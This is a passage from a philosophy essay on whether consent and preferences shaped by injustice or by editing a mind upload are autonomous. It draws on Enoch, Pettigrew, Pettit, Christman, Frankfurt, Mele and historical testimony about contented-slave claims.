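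Pettigrew's second objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. Imagine a society whose roles for women reward caring for others and whose roles for men reward looking after oneself. People adapt to these roles, so the women become moderately altruistic, the men become moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. To decide whether this society is oppressive, we need to know partly whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. If they are not, the women are simply getting what they want, and it is hard to see the oppression. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that no fact settles the matter.

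Enoch partly foresaw this. He says that the injustice cannot be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, but that an earlier violation of someone's autonomy can explain why her later preferences are not fully autonomous. This helps only if there was an earlier violation. It is hard to find one in the caring society, because the society began forming the women's preferences before they had any settled ones to override.

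Mara's case is easy. On Monday she was a competent adult who had said what she thought of the contract, and the firm rewrote her attitude to it without asking her. If people have any right over their own minds, the edit violated it, and we can say so without knowing what she wanted on Friday. The injustice of the edit therefore explains why her want is nonautonomous, and not the other way around.

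An unwanted operation wrongs the patient even if it succeeds, and it would be odd if people had less protection for their minds than for their bodies. This is a reason to reject a defence the firm might offer, that a right against edits only protects people from harm. That defence would make the argument circular again, because whether the edit harmed Mara depends on how good her new life is, which depends on whether her new wants count. The circle would be harder to avoid if the firm had composed a contented bookkeeper from scratch, because there would be no earlier person whose right it could have violated.

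The firm has a better argument from the kidnapped pianist. The same edit would have produced the same want if Mara had given her permission, so perhaps the injustice is incidental to the want, just as the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to the pianist's love of the piano. But the kidnapper did not lock anyone up to produce a pianist, whereas the firm edited Mara to make her want the contract, and did it because she had refused. A side effect of the edit would be a closer match for the love of the piano. If the edit happened to leave Mara fond of chess, that fondness might be as much her own as anyone's.

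In the variant where the firm tells her everything, Mara might claim Enoch's exception and say that she has made the want her own, because she knows how it arose and endorses it. But Enoch adds in a note that the motives behind such an endorsement should not have the same defect. Mara is glad to be rid of her old attitude at least partly because of the want the firm gave her. To remove the defect, she would need to approve of the want for reasons that come from values the firm did not change.

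If she freely agreed to the edit beforehand, the firm did not violate her rights, and Enoch's condition gives no reason to discount her signature. Enoch still thinks people who deliberately create circumstances that undermine their autonomy are not fully autonomous afterwards, though he calls such cases complicated.

### How much room an edit leaves

Pettigrew also takes up the subject in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA. He accepts that unjust social pressure can weaken consent and asks why it does so only sometimes. He answers that whether it weakens consent depends on how the pressure formed the preference.

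Suppose someone's family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment, until she sincerely wanted other people to have whatever they liked. She offers a visitor an ornament from her shelf. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does wrong to take it, though perhaps less wrong than if she had never offered. Or suppose a patient agrees to a very risky operation because every film, novel and school lesson has taught him that only productive lives have value. A surgeon who operates doesn't act well either.

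Pettigrew contrasts these people with Holt, who never wanted children but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises the childless, and has a child. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Make-believe games that once looked dull now seem a way to bond, and correcting the child, which once looked authoritarian, now seems a way to help a person find out who they want to be. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, because Holt came to value parenthood by attending to it. He compares Holt with a character of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, a woman who at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified but, after thinking about her more carefully, sees her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

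Pettigrew distinguishes these cases by how much room people have to exercise their agency and what resources they have for doing so. The punished child has little room to decide what to want, while the patient has room but lacks other ways of thinking about illness and work. Holt's partner and society forced Holt into contact with a child but left Holt to judge what parenthood was like. Pettigrew says that even the child and the patient keep some agency, which they would lose entirely if someone installed their preferences by involuntary hypnosis.

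Holt's case may not be so clear-cut. Elsewhere in the essay, Pettigrew notes that people also form preferences by rationalising decisions they have already made. A parent cannot undo the decision to become one, and so has a strong incentive to find make-believe rewarding. Holt might be unable to tell by introspection whether the preference came from attention or rationalisation, and an observer might not do much better.

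An edit is the same kind of influence as involuntary hypnosis. A punished child may rebel, and a patient surrounded by propaganda may come across a book with a different view. But nothing Mara did between Monday and Friday helped form her want, and she could not have resisted it at any point. The firm left her reasoning intact, but she had no chance to reason about what to want until the technician had already decided for her.

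She can use it now, and after ten years with the ledgers she might value them as Holt values parenthood. But it would be hard to show that attention had contributed anything, since she wanted the work just as much on her first day. A better comparison is a firm that never edits her but forces her to keep its books for a year. Suppose that by the end she has come to love the work by attending to it. On Pettigrew's view, her consent to a second year could be effective, even though the first year was forced labour.

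That helps slaveholders less than it seems to, because it matters what Mara attended to. Close attention to bookkeeping may reveal something that makes it worth doing, but it is much harder to see what anyone could discover about having no right to leave that would make it worth wanting. So she might validly agree to keep the books for another year without validly agreeing to bondage.

A cleverer firm could also edit her attention instead of her wants. It could make her find tidy columns fascinating and keep her from dwelling on wages. She would then come to want the job by attending to it, as Holt did, but a technician would have chosen what she noticed. Her consent still seems defective. If it is, then attending to a job is not enough to make the preference for it valid, and Holt's attention supports Holt's preference because nobody else was directing it.

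### Consent that is partly defective

Both philosophers think consent can be more or less defective. For Enoch, a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it and the more that injustice contributed to it. Edited Mara's preference ranks near the bottom on both measures. Rewriting someone's mind after she has refused is a grave violation, and it accounts for almost all of the difference between her preferences on Monday and Friday. Her preference would be more autonomous if she had been wavering on Monday and the technician had only tipped the balance, because her own deliberation would then have contributed more to it.

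It is less obvious how a partial defect in consent affects the permission it gives. Defects come in degrees, but a surgeon either has permission to cut or doesn't, so there must be a threshold. One could require sounder consent for larger sacrifices, as the smoker's cigarettes suggested earlier. A guest could then accept a cup of tea from the young woman, but her husband could not rely on her agreement to go hungry for years.

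Defective consent might instead make an act less wrong without making it permissible, as Pettigrew suggests about the ornament. The firm would then wrong Mara less by keeping her at her desk after editing her than by forcing her to do the same work unedited. The edit is itself a serious wrong, but it happens once and the service lasts for life, so over a long enough career, editing her might still wrong her less in total than forcing her. To avoid this uncomfortable result, one would have to deny that agreement the firm produced itself makes its conduct any less wrong, even if the same agreement would make an innocent third party's conduct less wrong.

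Enoch thinks defective consent removes one objection to interfering but is not in itself a reason to interfere, so the decision depends on other considerations. In the young woman's case, many of these count against interfering. Outsiders often misread such households, and a law against wives giving away their food would be absurd. Her sovereignty also still matters, though Enoch left the question of how much for a later article. In Mara's case, sovereignty counts both for and against enforcing the contract, because refusing to enforce it overrides her decision on Friday, while enforcing it takes away her final say over her work on every day after that.

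## The contented slave: freedom, autonomy and welfare

Slaveholders in the American South often defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were content. Opponents usually denied this, but philosophers have also asked what would follow if it were true.

Most of them think that a contented slave is still a slave, and they use this against theories that rely too heavily on what people want. If a person is free as long as nothing frustrates her wants, an owner could free a slave by removing her wish to leave while keeping the door locked. That is absurd, so any theory that implies it must be wrong. This is the happy-slave objection about freedom, and there are parallel objections about autonomy and welfare. They have different targets, so a person can accept one and reject another. For example, they might think that a contented slave is plainly unfree but has a pleasant life.

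The objection assumes that a slave could really be content. Historical evidence gives good reason to doubt most reports that slaves were.

### What slaves said, and to whom

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) about Colonel Lloyd, a planter who owned so many people that he did not know them all by sight. Lloyd met one of his slaves on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man did not recognise Lloyd and said no. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass wrote that because of such incidents, slaves nearly always told strangers that they were contented and had kind masters. He also wrote that people in the North took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, though slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

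Douglass did not deny that an owner could produce real contentment, but he thought it took drastic means. He wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", who could see nothing inconsistent in slavery. As a boy in Baltimore he lived with Hugh Auld, and heard Auld forbid his wife to go on teaching Douglass to read because learning would make him discontented. Reading did make him discontented, since it gave him arguments against slavery but no way out of it, and he sometimes envied slaves who could not read.

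In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright coined the term drapetomania for a supposed disease that made slaves run away. He blamed it on masters who treated their slaves as equals and on masters who were cruel. He recommended good food and housing, with whipping for slaves who became sulky for no reason he could see. With this diagnosis, he could treat contentment as evidence that slavery suited slaves and running away as a symptom of illness, so nothing a slave did could count against slavery. A firm that edits uploads could use the same reasoning to describe Mara's refusal on Monday as a fault in the scan and the edit as a repair.

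Much of the later testimony comes from the Federal Writers' Project, a government programme that interviewed more than 2,000 former slaves between 1936 and 1938. Most of the interviewers were white, and most of the people they interviewed were old, poor and living under segregation. Some hoped the interviewer could help them get a pension. In *Slavery Remembered* (1979), the historian Paul Escott compared what former slaves told white and Black interviewers. They spoke more favourably to white interviewers about their food, their treatment and their former owners. Susan Hamlin of Charleston told a white interviewer that her master had been a good man, but she told a Black interviewer, Augustus Ladson, about whippings and families screaming as owners sold their relatives. Nobody assigned the interviewers at random, and white and Black interviewers may have written up their notes differently,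 but the pattern is what one would expect if people were afraid to speak plainly.

None of these doubts applies to edited Mara. She would give the same answer to a friend as to the firm, and nobody has threatened her. She isn't thoughtless in Douglass's sense, because she can explain what the contract takes from her and follow an argument against signing it. Douglass's owners could make people content only by keeping them ignorant, but an editor can leave a person's knowledge intact and change how much she cares about it.

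A real firm's claim to have produced such a worker would not deserve trust, because an upload might praise her owner out of fear of deletion or another edit, just as Lloyd's slaves praised him out of fear of being sold. Mara's contentment, though, is real by stipulation, so a critic of her contract cannot reply, as opponents of slavery usually could, that the person called happy is not. The critic has to explain what is wrong with her bondage even though she is happy.

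### Freedom and open doors

The argument about freedom counted against the view that a person is unfree only when someone prevents her from doing what she wants. Berlin wrote as if this were true in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, but he corrected himself in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). There he wrote that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person and how wide, whether or not she wants to go through them. Even in the lecture, he had rejected the Stoic idea that a slave can free himself by giving up the wants his master frustrates. He allowed that such self-denial might bring serenity or strength, but he did not see how it could increase anyone's liberty.

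On Berlin's corrected view, Mara is unfree once she has signed, because she may not leave. Her wish to stay makes no difference.

The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He started from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that a locked door to a tennis court is no obstacle to someone who has no wish to play. Pettit agrees with Berlin that this makes freedom too easy to get, because people could become free by adapting their wants to their restrictions. But he thinks Berlin's own view has a similar fault. If freedom only requires open doors, a prisoner could free himself by flattering the warden into leaving every door unlocked. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as becoming free by adapting his wants, because the warden could still lock the doors whenever he liked. For Pettit, a person is free only if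 the doors are open and nobody has the power to close them at will. He calls being subject to such power domination.

The three views differ on whether Mara's choice between staying and leaving is free. For Hobbes, she is free if she can stay, since that is what she prefers. For Berlin, she must also be able to leave. For Pettit, she must be able to do either without depending on the firm's goodwill. If the firm cancelled the contract and told her she could leave whenever she liked, but kept full control of her file, she would be free on Berlin's view but dominated on Pettit's. By Pettit's standard, most uploads running on other people's hardware would be unfree unless the law restrained the owners.

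Pettit's extension is easier to dispute than Berlin's correction, because a prisoner who stops wanting to leave is still locked in, while one who flatters the warden can walk out. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend views closer to Berlin's, reply that they can explain what the flatterer lacks without mentioning domination. On their account, he cannot both speak his mind and keep the doors open, so he has fewer combinations of options than someone who does not need the warden's favour.

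One can still defend the view that freedom depends on wants, even if Berlin is right that a locked door counts whether or not anyone wants to use it. Some doors matter more than others, and it is hard to say which without considering what people want. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. If we counted only the occasions on which the state stopped people from doing things, Albania might count as freer. Taylor thought that was ridiculous, because religion matters much more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. But if the importance of leaving depends on Mara's present values, the contract has closed a door that hardly matters, and the editor has again made her freer by changing her wants. Berlin partly anticipated this, writing that the importance of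 an option depends on the value society places on it as well as on its place in the person's own plans. Most people place a very high value on being able to leave an employer, so by that measure the contract still takes away a great deal of Mara's freedom.

The firm therefore can't claim that Mara's happiness makes her free. It can still claim that she consented to give up her freedom, as a soldier does by enlisting for several years. Showing that she is unfree does not refute that claim.

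### Control over one's life

The argument about autonomy is aimed at structural accounts, which count a slave who endorses her position at every level as autonomous. But a person who lives under a master's orders surely does not govern her own life. Gerald Dworkin, however, accepted in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that a person could define himself as a slave and be autonomous in doing so.

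Philosophers often test the argument on a free woman instead of a slave. In 1973 Thomas Hill described the Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to the city where he wants to work, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* notes that she seems to identify wholeheartedly with her role, which on Frankfurt's structural account makes her preference autonomous.

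Marina Oshana denies that control over one's own motives is enough for autonomy. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), she argues that an autonomous person must also have real power and authority over the choices that shape her life. A feudal serf lacked autonomy because his lord controlled his everyday life, whatever the serf thought about it. Similarly, Oshana attributes the Deferential Wife's lack of autonomy to the position she occupies, not to her wish to occupy it.

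Oshana's view differs from accounts that rule out autonomous wishes for subservience because of their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison. While he is out, rational and competent, he is autonomous despite his wish, and he would lose his autonomy only if he went back. The encyclopedia also describes her view as global, meaning that it concerns the condition of a person's life over time. A slave who lacks autonomy in this sense might still make particular choices autonomously.

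That matters for edited Mara, because she is asked to consent on Friday, before her service begins. If the firm would let her go on Friday, she resembles the released prisoner. She could be autonomous when she signs, even though the service she agrees to will end her autonomy. Oshana's argument would then be an objection to the service but not to her consent. To object to her consent as well, one would have to add that nobody can validly give up so much control.

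It is also plausible that Mara already lacked autonomy on Friday, because the firm controlled the hardware she ran on and had shown that it would use that control to edit her mind. But the firm also controlled the hardware on Monday. If its control makes her signature non-autonomous, it seems to make her refusal non-autonomous too.

The critic can accept this, because a refusal needs less to support it than consent does. A prison doctor may not operate on a prisoner who refuses, even though the prisoner has very little control over his life. If the prisoner agrees, the doctor should check carefully whether the prison pressured him. Mara's lack of power on both days would therefore be a reason to doubt her consent on Friday, but not to override her refusal on Monday.

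The philosopher John Christman thinks views like Oshana's rule out too much. A review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. On some views, a soldier who affirms this code after long reflection still isn't autonomous. Christman calls such views perfectionist because they build a particular ideal of how to live into the definition of autonomy. He objects that Oshana's account leaves room only for an egalitarian society. He also thinks it disrespectful to treat people as non-autonomous merely because they accept a subordinate role, since this discounts their voices in arguments about their own lives. According to the review, he wants to leave "the most room for disparate voices", including those of people whose traditions conflict with Western individualism.

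Andrea Westlund, who raises a similar worry about disrespect, imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is willing to answer people who challenge her commitments, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund regards only the first as autonomous. Edited Mara would easily meet this condition, since she will discuss the contract with anyone who asks. But a technician could write that willingness into her file along with the desire to serve, so it is weak evidence that she, rather than the technician, decided what she wants.

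The charge of disrespect seems stronger against people who call a subordinate woman's values defective than against Oshana. We don't insult a prisoner by saying that other people control his life, and a committee can take a member's reasons seriously and still vote against her. A critic of Mara's contract can likewise treat her as a competent adult and say that the firm has power over her that nobody should have. A court would disrespect her if it then refused to hear from her. Christman's point is a good reason to hear what Mara thinks before deciding what to do for her, but it does not show that she controls her life.

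Christman's position doesn't help the firm much either. He objects to judging people's autonomy by the roles they accept, but his own historical test of autonomy depends on how they came to accept them.

Khader reports that feminist philosophers disagree about whether a woman who believes on reflection that wives should submit can be autonomous. Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that both sides are partly right.

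He begins with a dilemma. If autonomy is rule by one's own self, then deference can be autonomous, because it may be among a person's deepest values. Human psychology is flexible enough for almost any value to become part of who someone is. But if we say that deferential values undermine autonomy even when they belong to her deepest self, we need to explain what this has to do with self-government. Her values may be false, but being wrong about what matters is not obviously a failure to govern oneself.

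Garnett's solution is to treat deference as a relation in which one person rules another. A deferential person treats someone else's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. She may have chosen this arrangement autonomously, but under it another person largely decides what she does. Garnett compares such a life to a ghost-written book. He adds that Pettit's theory misses this loss. The Deferential Wife's husband may have no power to coerce her, so he doesn't dominate her in Pettit's sense, but she still does whatever he wants.

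On Garnett's account, it matters exactly what the editor changed in the upload. Suppose the firm gave Mara a love of bookkeeping and a willingness to do it without pay or the right to leave. If a manager then told her to give up the ledgers and answer the telephone, she would be disappointed and might argue, because the manager's wishes are not her reason for working. Suppose instead that the firm made her want whatever the firm wants. She would then switch to the telephone gladly. This second Mara would be living a ghost-written life even if she had never signed anything and could leave tomorrow. The first Mara lost control over her life mainly through the contract, so releasing her from it would give much of that control back.

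### Whether contentment is good for a slave

The argument about welfare opposes theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories imply that a slave who wants little beyond what she has is doing well. Nussbaum rejected the same conclusion about contented but malnourished women. She holds that welfare must include things such as health, education and freedom, whether or not the person wants them.

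Harriet Baber replies, in *Adaptive Preference* (2007), that the people in Nussbaum's examples are usually not getting what they want. A woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be destitute prefers the marriage to destitution, but that does not mean she prefers it to a decent income and a safe home. Even on a theory that bases welfare on preferences, her life can be going badly, because she would much rather have something else.

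This reply fits many real cases, and the historical evidence supports it. People who told white visitors that they had been treated well as slaves did not necessarily prefer slavery to freedom. But the reply does not work for edited Mara, who would turn down a salary and the right to leave. A defender of preference theories who relies on Baber must either explain Mara's loss in another way or accept that the contract is good for her.

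Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that a preference does not matter less to a person's welfare just because it is adaptive. Something else must explain why satisfying some preferences seems to do people little good. Mara's case supports him in one respect, because her want is not adaptive in Elster's sense, yet satisfying it raises the same doubts about her welfare as satisfying the wants of someone who has adapted to slavery. Critics who blame adaptation itself therefore seem to have misidentified what makes such preferences suspect.

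In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner proposes that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is happy if she is satisfied with her life, and her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. Sumner normally accepts people's reports about their own lives, but he allows us to doubt a report when the person lacks important information or when conditioning has shaped the standards she judges by. On this view, a slave's contentment doesn't settle whether her life is going well. Mara's happiness may be neither informed nor autonomous if she doesn't know about the edit, and it may still not be autonomous if she does.

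Sumner's proposal explains why we should not simply accept Mara's own account of how well she is doing, but it doesn't provide a better one. It would give a court deciding how much compensation the firm owed her a reason to set aside her report that she had lost nothing, but no obvious way to measure the loss. It would also be odd to say that her happiness does her no good. If the firm had botched the edit, so that she worked just as hard but was miserable, she would surely be worse off than she is now.

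Derek Parfit raised a different problem for preference theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines giving you an addictive drug. Each morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you have to wait more than an hour. Parfit gives you all the injections you need, so you never have to wait. The injections bring no pleasure, and your life is otherwise unchanged.

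Suppose we score a life by adding up the strength of its satisfied desires and subtracting the strength of its frustrated ones. After forty years, the drug will have added about 14,600 very strong desires, all of them satisfied. By this score it has greatly improved your life, but hardly anyone would want to start taking it. Creating a want and then satisfying it seems to do a person no good in itself.

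Parfit suggested that a preference theory should count only what he called global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. This gives the right result about the drug, because most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however many desires it satisfied. Edited Mara is a harder case because the firm changed her view of her whole life, and she now prefers a life of service. Parfit's drug adds a local craving but leaves the person's view of her whole life intact, so that view can still count against the drug.

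The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses Richard Arneson's version of the problem, which is closer to her case. Arneson imagines that he is married, devoted to his family and friends, and fond of philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as desires for mindless work and television. He would get more of what he wanted over his whole life. In the essay's adaptation, the pill would make him want to read science all day, and he would be happy without the pill but happier with it. The essay explicitly connects the example to uploads, since a technology that can reprogram conscious software could do to minds what the pill does to Arneson.

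The philosopher John Rawls had complained that theories which recommend such a trade treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for more satisfaction. The essay proposes a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but neither good nor bad in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. On this view, giving Arneson the pill against his will frustrates his existing attachments, and no amount of later satisfaction makes up for that.

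On this view, the edit made things worse for Mara, because on Monday she wanted to be paid and to be free to leave. Her later pleasure in the ledgers doesn't compensate for that loss. The reasoning does not depend on her being secretly unhappy, so it fits her case better than most of the literature on oppressed people does.

A difficulty for this view is that some of the best things in people's lives come from wants they did not always have. Someone who had no interest in music as a child may come to love it at thirty. If creating and satisfying a want never benefits anyone in itself, her new love of music improves her life only if it serves something she already wanted, such as having something to enjoy. Perhaps it does, but then edited Mara might say that her work serves a wish to be happy, which she also had on Monday. The difference may be that music gave the listener something without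 frustrating wants she cared about more.

Rosa Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) offers a way to describe what happened to Mara without choosing between what she wanted on Monday and what she wanted on Friday. Terlazzo argues that the same preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. An experience may change someone so much that an unattractive way of life becomes the best one for the person she now is. Judged from before the change, a different change may still have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that this can happen on most of the main theories of welfare, including those based on pleasure and those based on an objective list of goods.

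On this view, bookkeeping may now be better for Mara than most other jobs, even though being edited on Monday to want it so much was bad for her. Anyone deciding whether to take the ledgers away has to consider what would be good for her as she is now. But the firm can't defend the edit by saying the work suits her now, because on Monday it could have paid her or let her go instead.

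## Ann and Beth: values installed overnight

Many doubts about Mara's consent stem from her history. Her reasoning is sound and she approves of what she wants, but a technician installed the desire. To test whether that history matters in itself, we can compare two people who have the same values now but acquired them differently. The philosopher Alfred Mele described such a pair in *Autonomous Agents* (1995).

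Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her devotion grew over years of thinking about what to do with her life. Beth, her colleague, is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. She has thought about her life as carefully as Ann has, and believes long days in the office would ruin it. Their dean would like Beth to be more like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. The brainwashers finish in one night. The next day Beth is eager to get to her desk. The change puzzles her, and she decides her old life must have gone stale without her noticing. When she reflects on her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly.

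Mara is in much the same position if the firm tells her nothing, down to the mistaken explanation of why she changed her mind.

### The argument against structural accounts

Structural accounts consider only a person's present wants and values, and Beth's case leads to a short argument against all of them.

1. After the brainwashing, Beth's wants, her values and her attitudes to both match Ann's in every respect that matters on a structural account.
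2. If a structural account is true, a person's autonomy in pursuing her work depends only on those present facts.
3. So if a structural account is true, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous in pursuing philosophy.
4. Ann is autonomous in pursuing philosophy, and Beth is not.
5. Therefore no structural account is true.

A defender could challenge premise 1 by looking for a difference between the two women as they are now. Beth, unlike Ann, has a false belief about why she loves her work, but she might well keep her new values after learning the truth. Beth also remembers preferring her old life, but so does anyone who discovers philosophy at forty, and such memories don't make a new interest any less the person's own.

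Premise 2 is only a definition of a structural account, so most of the dispute is about premise 4. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of such an account, accepted that someone in Beth's position acts on values that are fully hers.

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and will take it whatever happens. The unwilling addict also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on that desire instead. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. On his account, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped himself.

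Critics asked why a second-order want should represent a person any more than a first-order one does. She might wish to be rid of it too, which would require a third-order want to settle the matter, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she has no reservations about the want and no interest in changing it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing of such a person that "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt also required that the person's attitudes be reasonably well integrated with the rest of their mind. A clumsy edit that left Mara with a single bizarre enthusiasm might fail this requirement, but the edit in the story would meet it.

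Frankfurt applied his view to manipulation in 2002. He accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and he held that the person would then be morally responsible for what they did with it. He reasoned that circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and he thought it made no difference whether these were natural forces or another person's design.

This reply is serious because Ann did not choose what formed her any more than Beth did. But people can help shape what they become without choosing everything that forms them. At each stage, Ann could ask whether philosophy was worth the next year of her life, and her answer affected what she came to care about. Beth had asked and answered the same question, but the dean made her answer irrelevant.

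Frankfurt was also writing about responsibility, and a person may be responsible for her actions without having given valid consent. Suppose that Mara, after the edit, falsifies an invoice to save the firm money, knowing that this is fraud. One could agree with Frankfurt that she is to blame, because she understood what she was doing and did it wholeheartedly, without agreeing that the firm may hold her to the contract. Blaming her is a judgment about what she did to others, whereas the firm, in citing her signature, claims a right over her based on an attitude that it wrote into her file itself. So a follower of Frankfurt could treat Mara as a responsible adult and still refuse to enforce the agreement, though they would need some reason other than a lack of autonomy.

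Beth's new life is harmless, which may make it easier to accept as hers. In one of the starker examples from Mele's later work, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind receives a ruthless killer's values overnight and acts on them the next morning. Mele thinks readers can easily feel that she isn't responsible for what she does, even if they eventually decide that she is.

### Going around a person's judgement

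Mele's explanation is that the dean bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as the capacities to assess one's values critically, endorse them and sustain them. Someone who argues with Beth, even dishonestly, has to convince her, and she can examine the argument first. The brainwashers installed her new values before she could examine them.

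On Mele's view, bypassing alone does not make a value non-autonomous. In *Autonomous Agents* he held that a person does not possess a value autonomously if she acquired it by a process that bypassed these capacities, she did not arrange the process, she cannot in practice get rid of the value, and any other attitudes she had that supported it arrived in the same way.

This fits Mara's case closely. The edit bypassed her capacities, and she didn't arrange it, unless she agreed to it beforehand. Whether she could get rid of the desire it gave her depends on how the technician wrote it. If she could reason her way out of it with a week's hard thought, she would be able to reject it in a way Beth can't. The condition about supporting attitudes applies differently to the two things she wants. Mara may already have enjoyed bookkeeping on Monday, and that enjoyment would support her new devotion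 to the ledgers. But she had no attitude on Monday that supported giving up the right to leave. She might therefore hold her love of the work autonomously, but not her wish to be bound to it.

Another of Mele's examples shows why it matters which attitude the editor changed. Phil believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody ever deserves praise or blame. He is kind, though, and often spends weekends helping a charity build houses. One night surgeons replace his belief with the opposite one. In the morning he goes off to build a house as usual, and for the first time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to disagree. The surgery bypassed Phil's judgement completely, but he already had his motive for building the house, whereas the technician gave Mara her motive for signing.

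Mele has also offered a narrower condition for responsibility. On this version, a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

- for years her values ruled out even a desire to do it;
- she was responsible for having those values;
- recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them so that the action became attractive;
- she now either cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of values that the manipulation gave her.

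It is not clear that Mara meets this condition. She refused the contract on Monday, but as a tired bookkeeper she might have felt some pull towards a life without rent or job interviews, in which case her values did not rule out the desire. The edit was also small compared with Beth's. This should not reassure the firm much, because Mele says only that meeting the condition removes responsibility, not that everyone who fails to meet it is responsible, let alone that their consent is valid. Still, a careful firm could use the condition as a guide, choosing uploads who are already wavering and changing them as little as possible.

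Philosophers who think history matters disagree about whether a person needs the right kind of past or only has to avoid the wrong kind. Their disagreement affects Mara's refusal as well as her signature. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people become responsible by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly praise or blame. They must base this view on evidence, which presumably includes what happened when they acted. Mele requires only that a person not have the wrong kind of history. He is cautious because of imaginary beings that have no past. In one of his stories, scientists keep a cloned body unconscious for years and then give it a copy of a living person's psychology, including apparent memories. The being wakes up facing a moral decision and lives for at most a minute. Mele does not know whether it is responsible for what it decides.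 He thinks it is a different person from the one whose psychology it received, but he allows that others may disagree.

Mara's upload was in a similar position on Monday, when the firm started a program with a bookkeeper's memories and soon afterwards asked it to work for nothing. If the upload is a new person, and if a decision has authority only when whoever makes it has acted before, then her refusal on Monday may have no more authority than her signature on Friday. The firm would welcome this result, but it does not follow on Mele's weaker requirement, because the scan preserved the bookkeeper's values and nobody altered them to get a refusal.

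However, the weaker requirement, that only the wrong kind of history matters, makes it harder to object to a bookkeeper whom the firm created from nothing and who was content from her first moment. Mele imagined such a being, Athena, magically created with all her values in place. He thought she might hold them autonomously, but he also made her able to shed any of them, an ability that a firm wanting reliable staff would be unlikely to include.

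### Whether she would object if she knew

John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy that depends on the person's own attitude to how her desires arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's 1991 version. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

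Ann passes, because she would have let her love of philosophy grow if she had watched it growing. Beth fails, because she had already turned the dean down and would surely have stopped his brainwashers if she had caught them. Mara fails for the same reason, at least if we ask about the woman who refused on Monday. An edit takes only a moment, and afterward she no longer wants to resist it.

But if we always ask what the person would have said at the start, the test gives the wrong answer in other cases. A bigot might accept one dinner invitation after another from the new family next door until, after some years, he is ashamed of what he used to think. He would have stayed at home if he had seen at the start where the dinners were leading, but his tolerance still seems to be his own.

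In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead how the person would react now. On his account, she is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting repeatedly, in a variety of conditions, on the trait and how she came to have it. To be alienated is to both feel and judge that she could not make the trait part of an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must also be free of distortion. The former bigot passes this test easily, because he can tell the story of the dinners with some embarrassment about his earlier self but none about his present beliefs.

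A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the test is too easy to pass, because the reflection need never take place. Someone who has never examined their values could count as fully autonomous, as long as they would not have minded what they found if they had. Mara's case raises the opposite problem, because in one variant she does reflect on the edit, knowing all the facts, and approves.

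The firm could arrange this with two edits. The first makes her want the contract. If the technician stopped there, she might watch the recording of Monday's interview, hear herself refuse, and feel sick at what the firm had done to her. She would then be alienated from the desire, and Christman could say that it was not autonomous. So the technician also edits her reaction, and when she learns where the desire came from, she feels mild interest and then gratitude. She can reflect on it in the morning or at night, cheerful or tired, alone or with a hostile lawyer, without ever feeling alienated.

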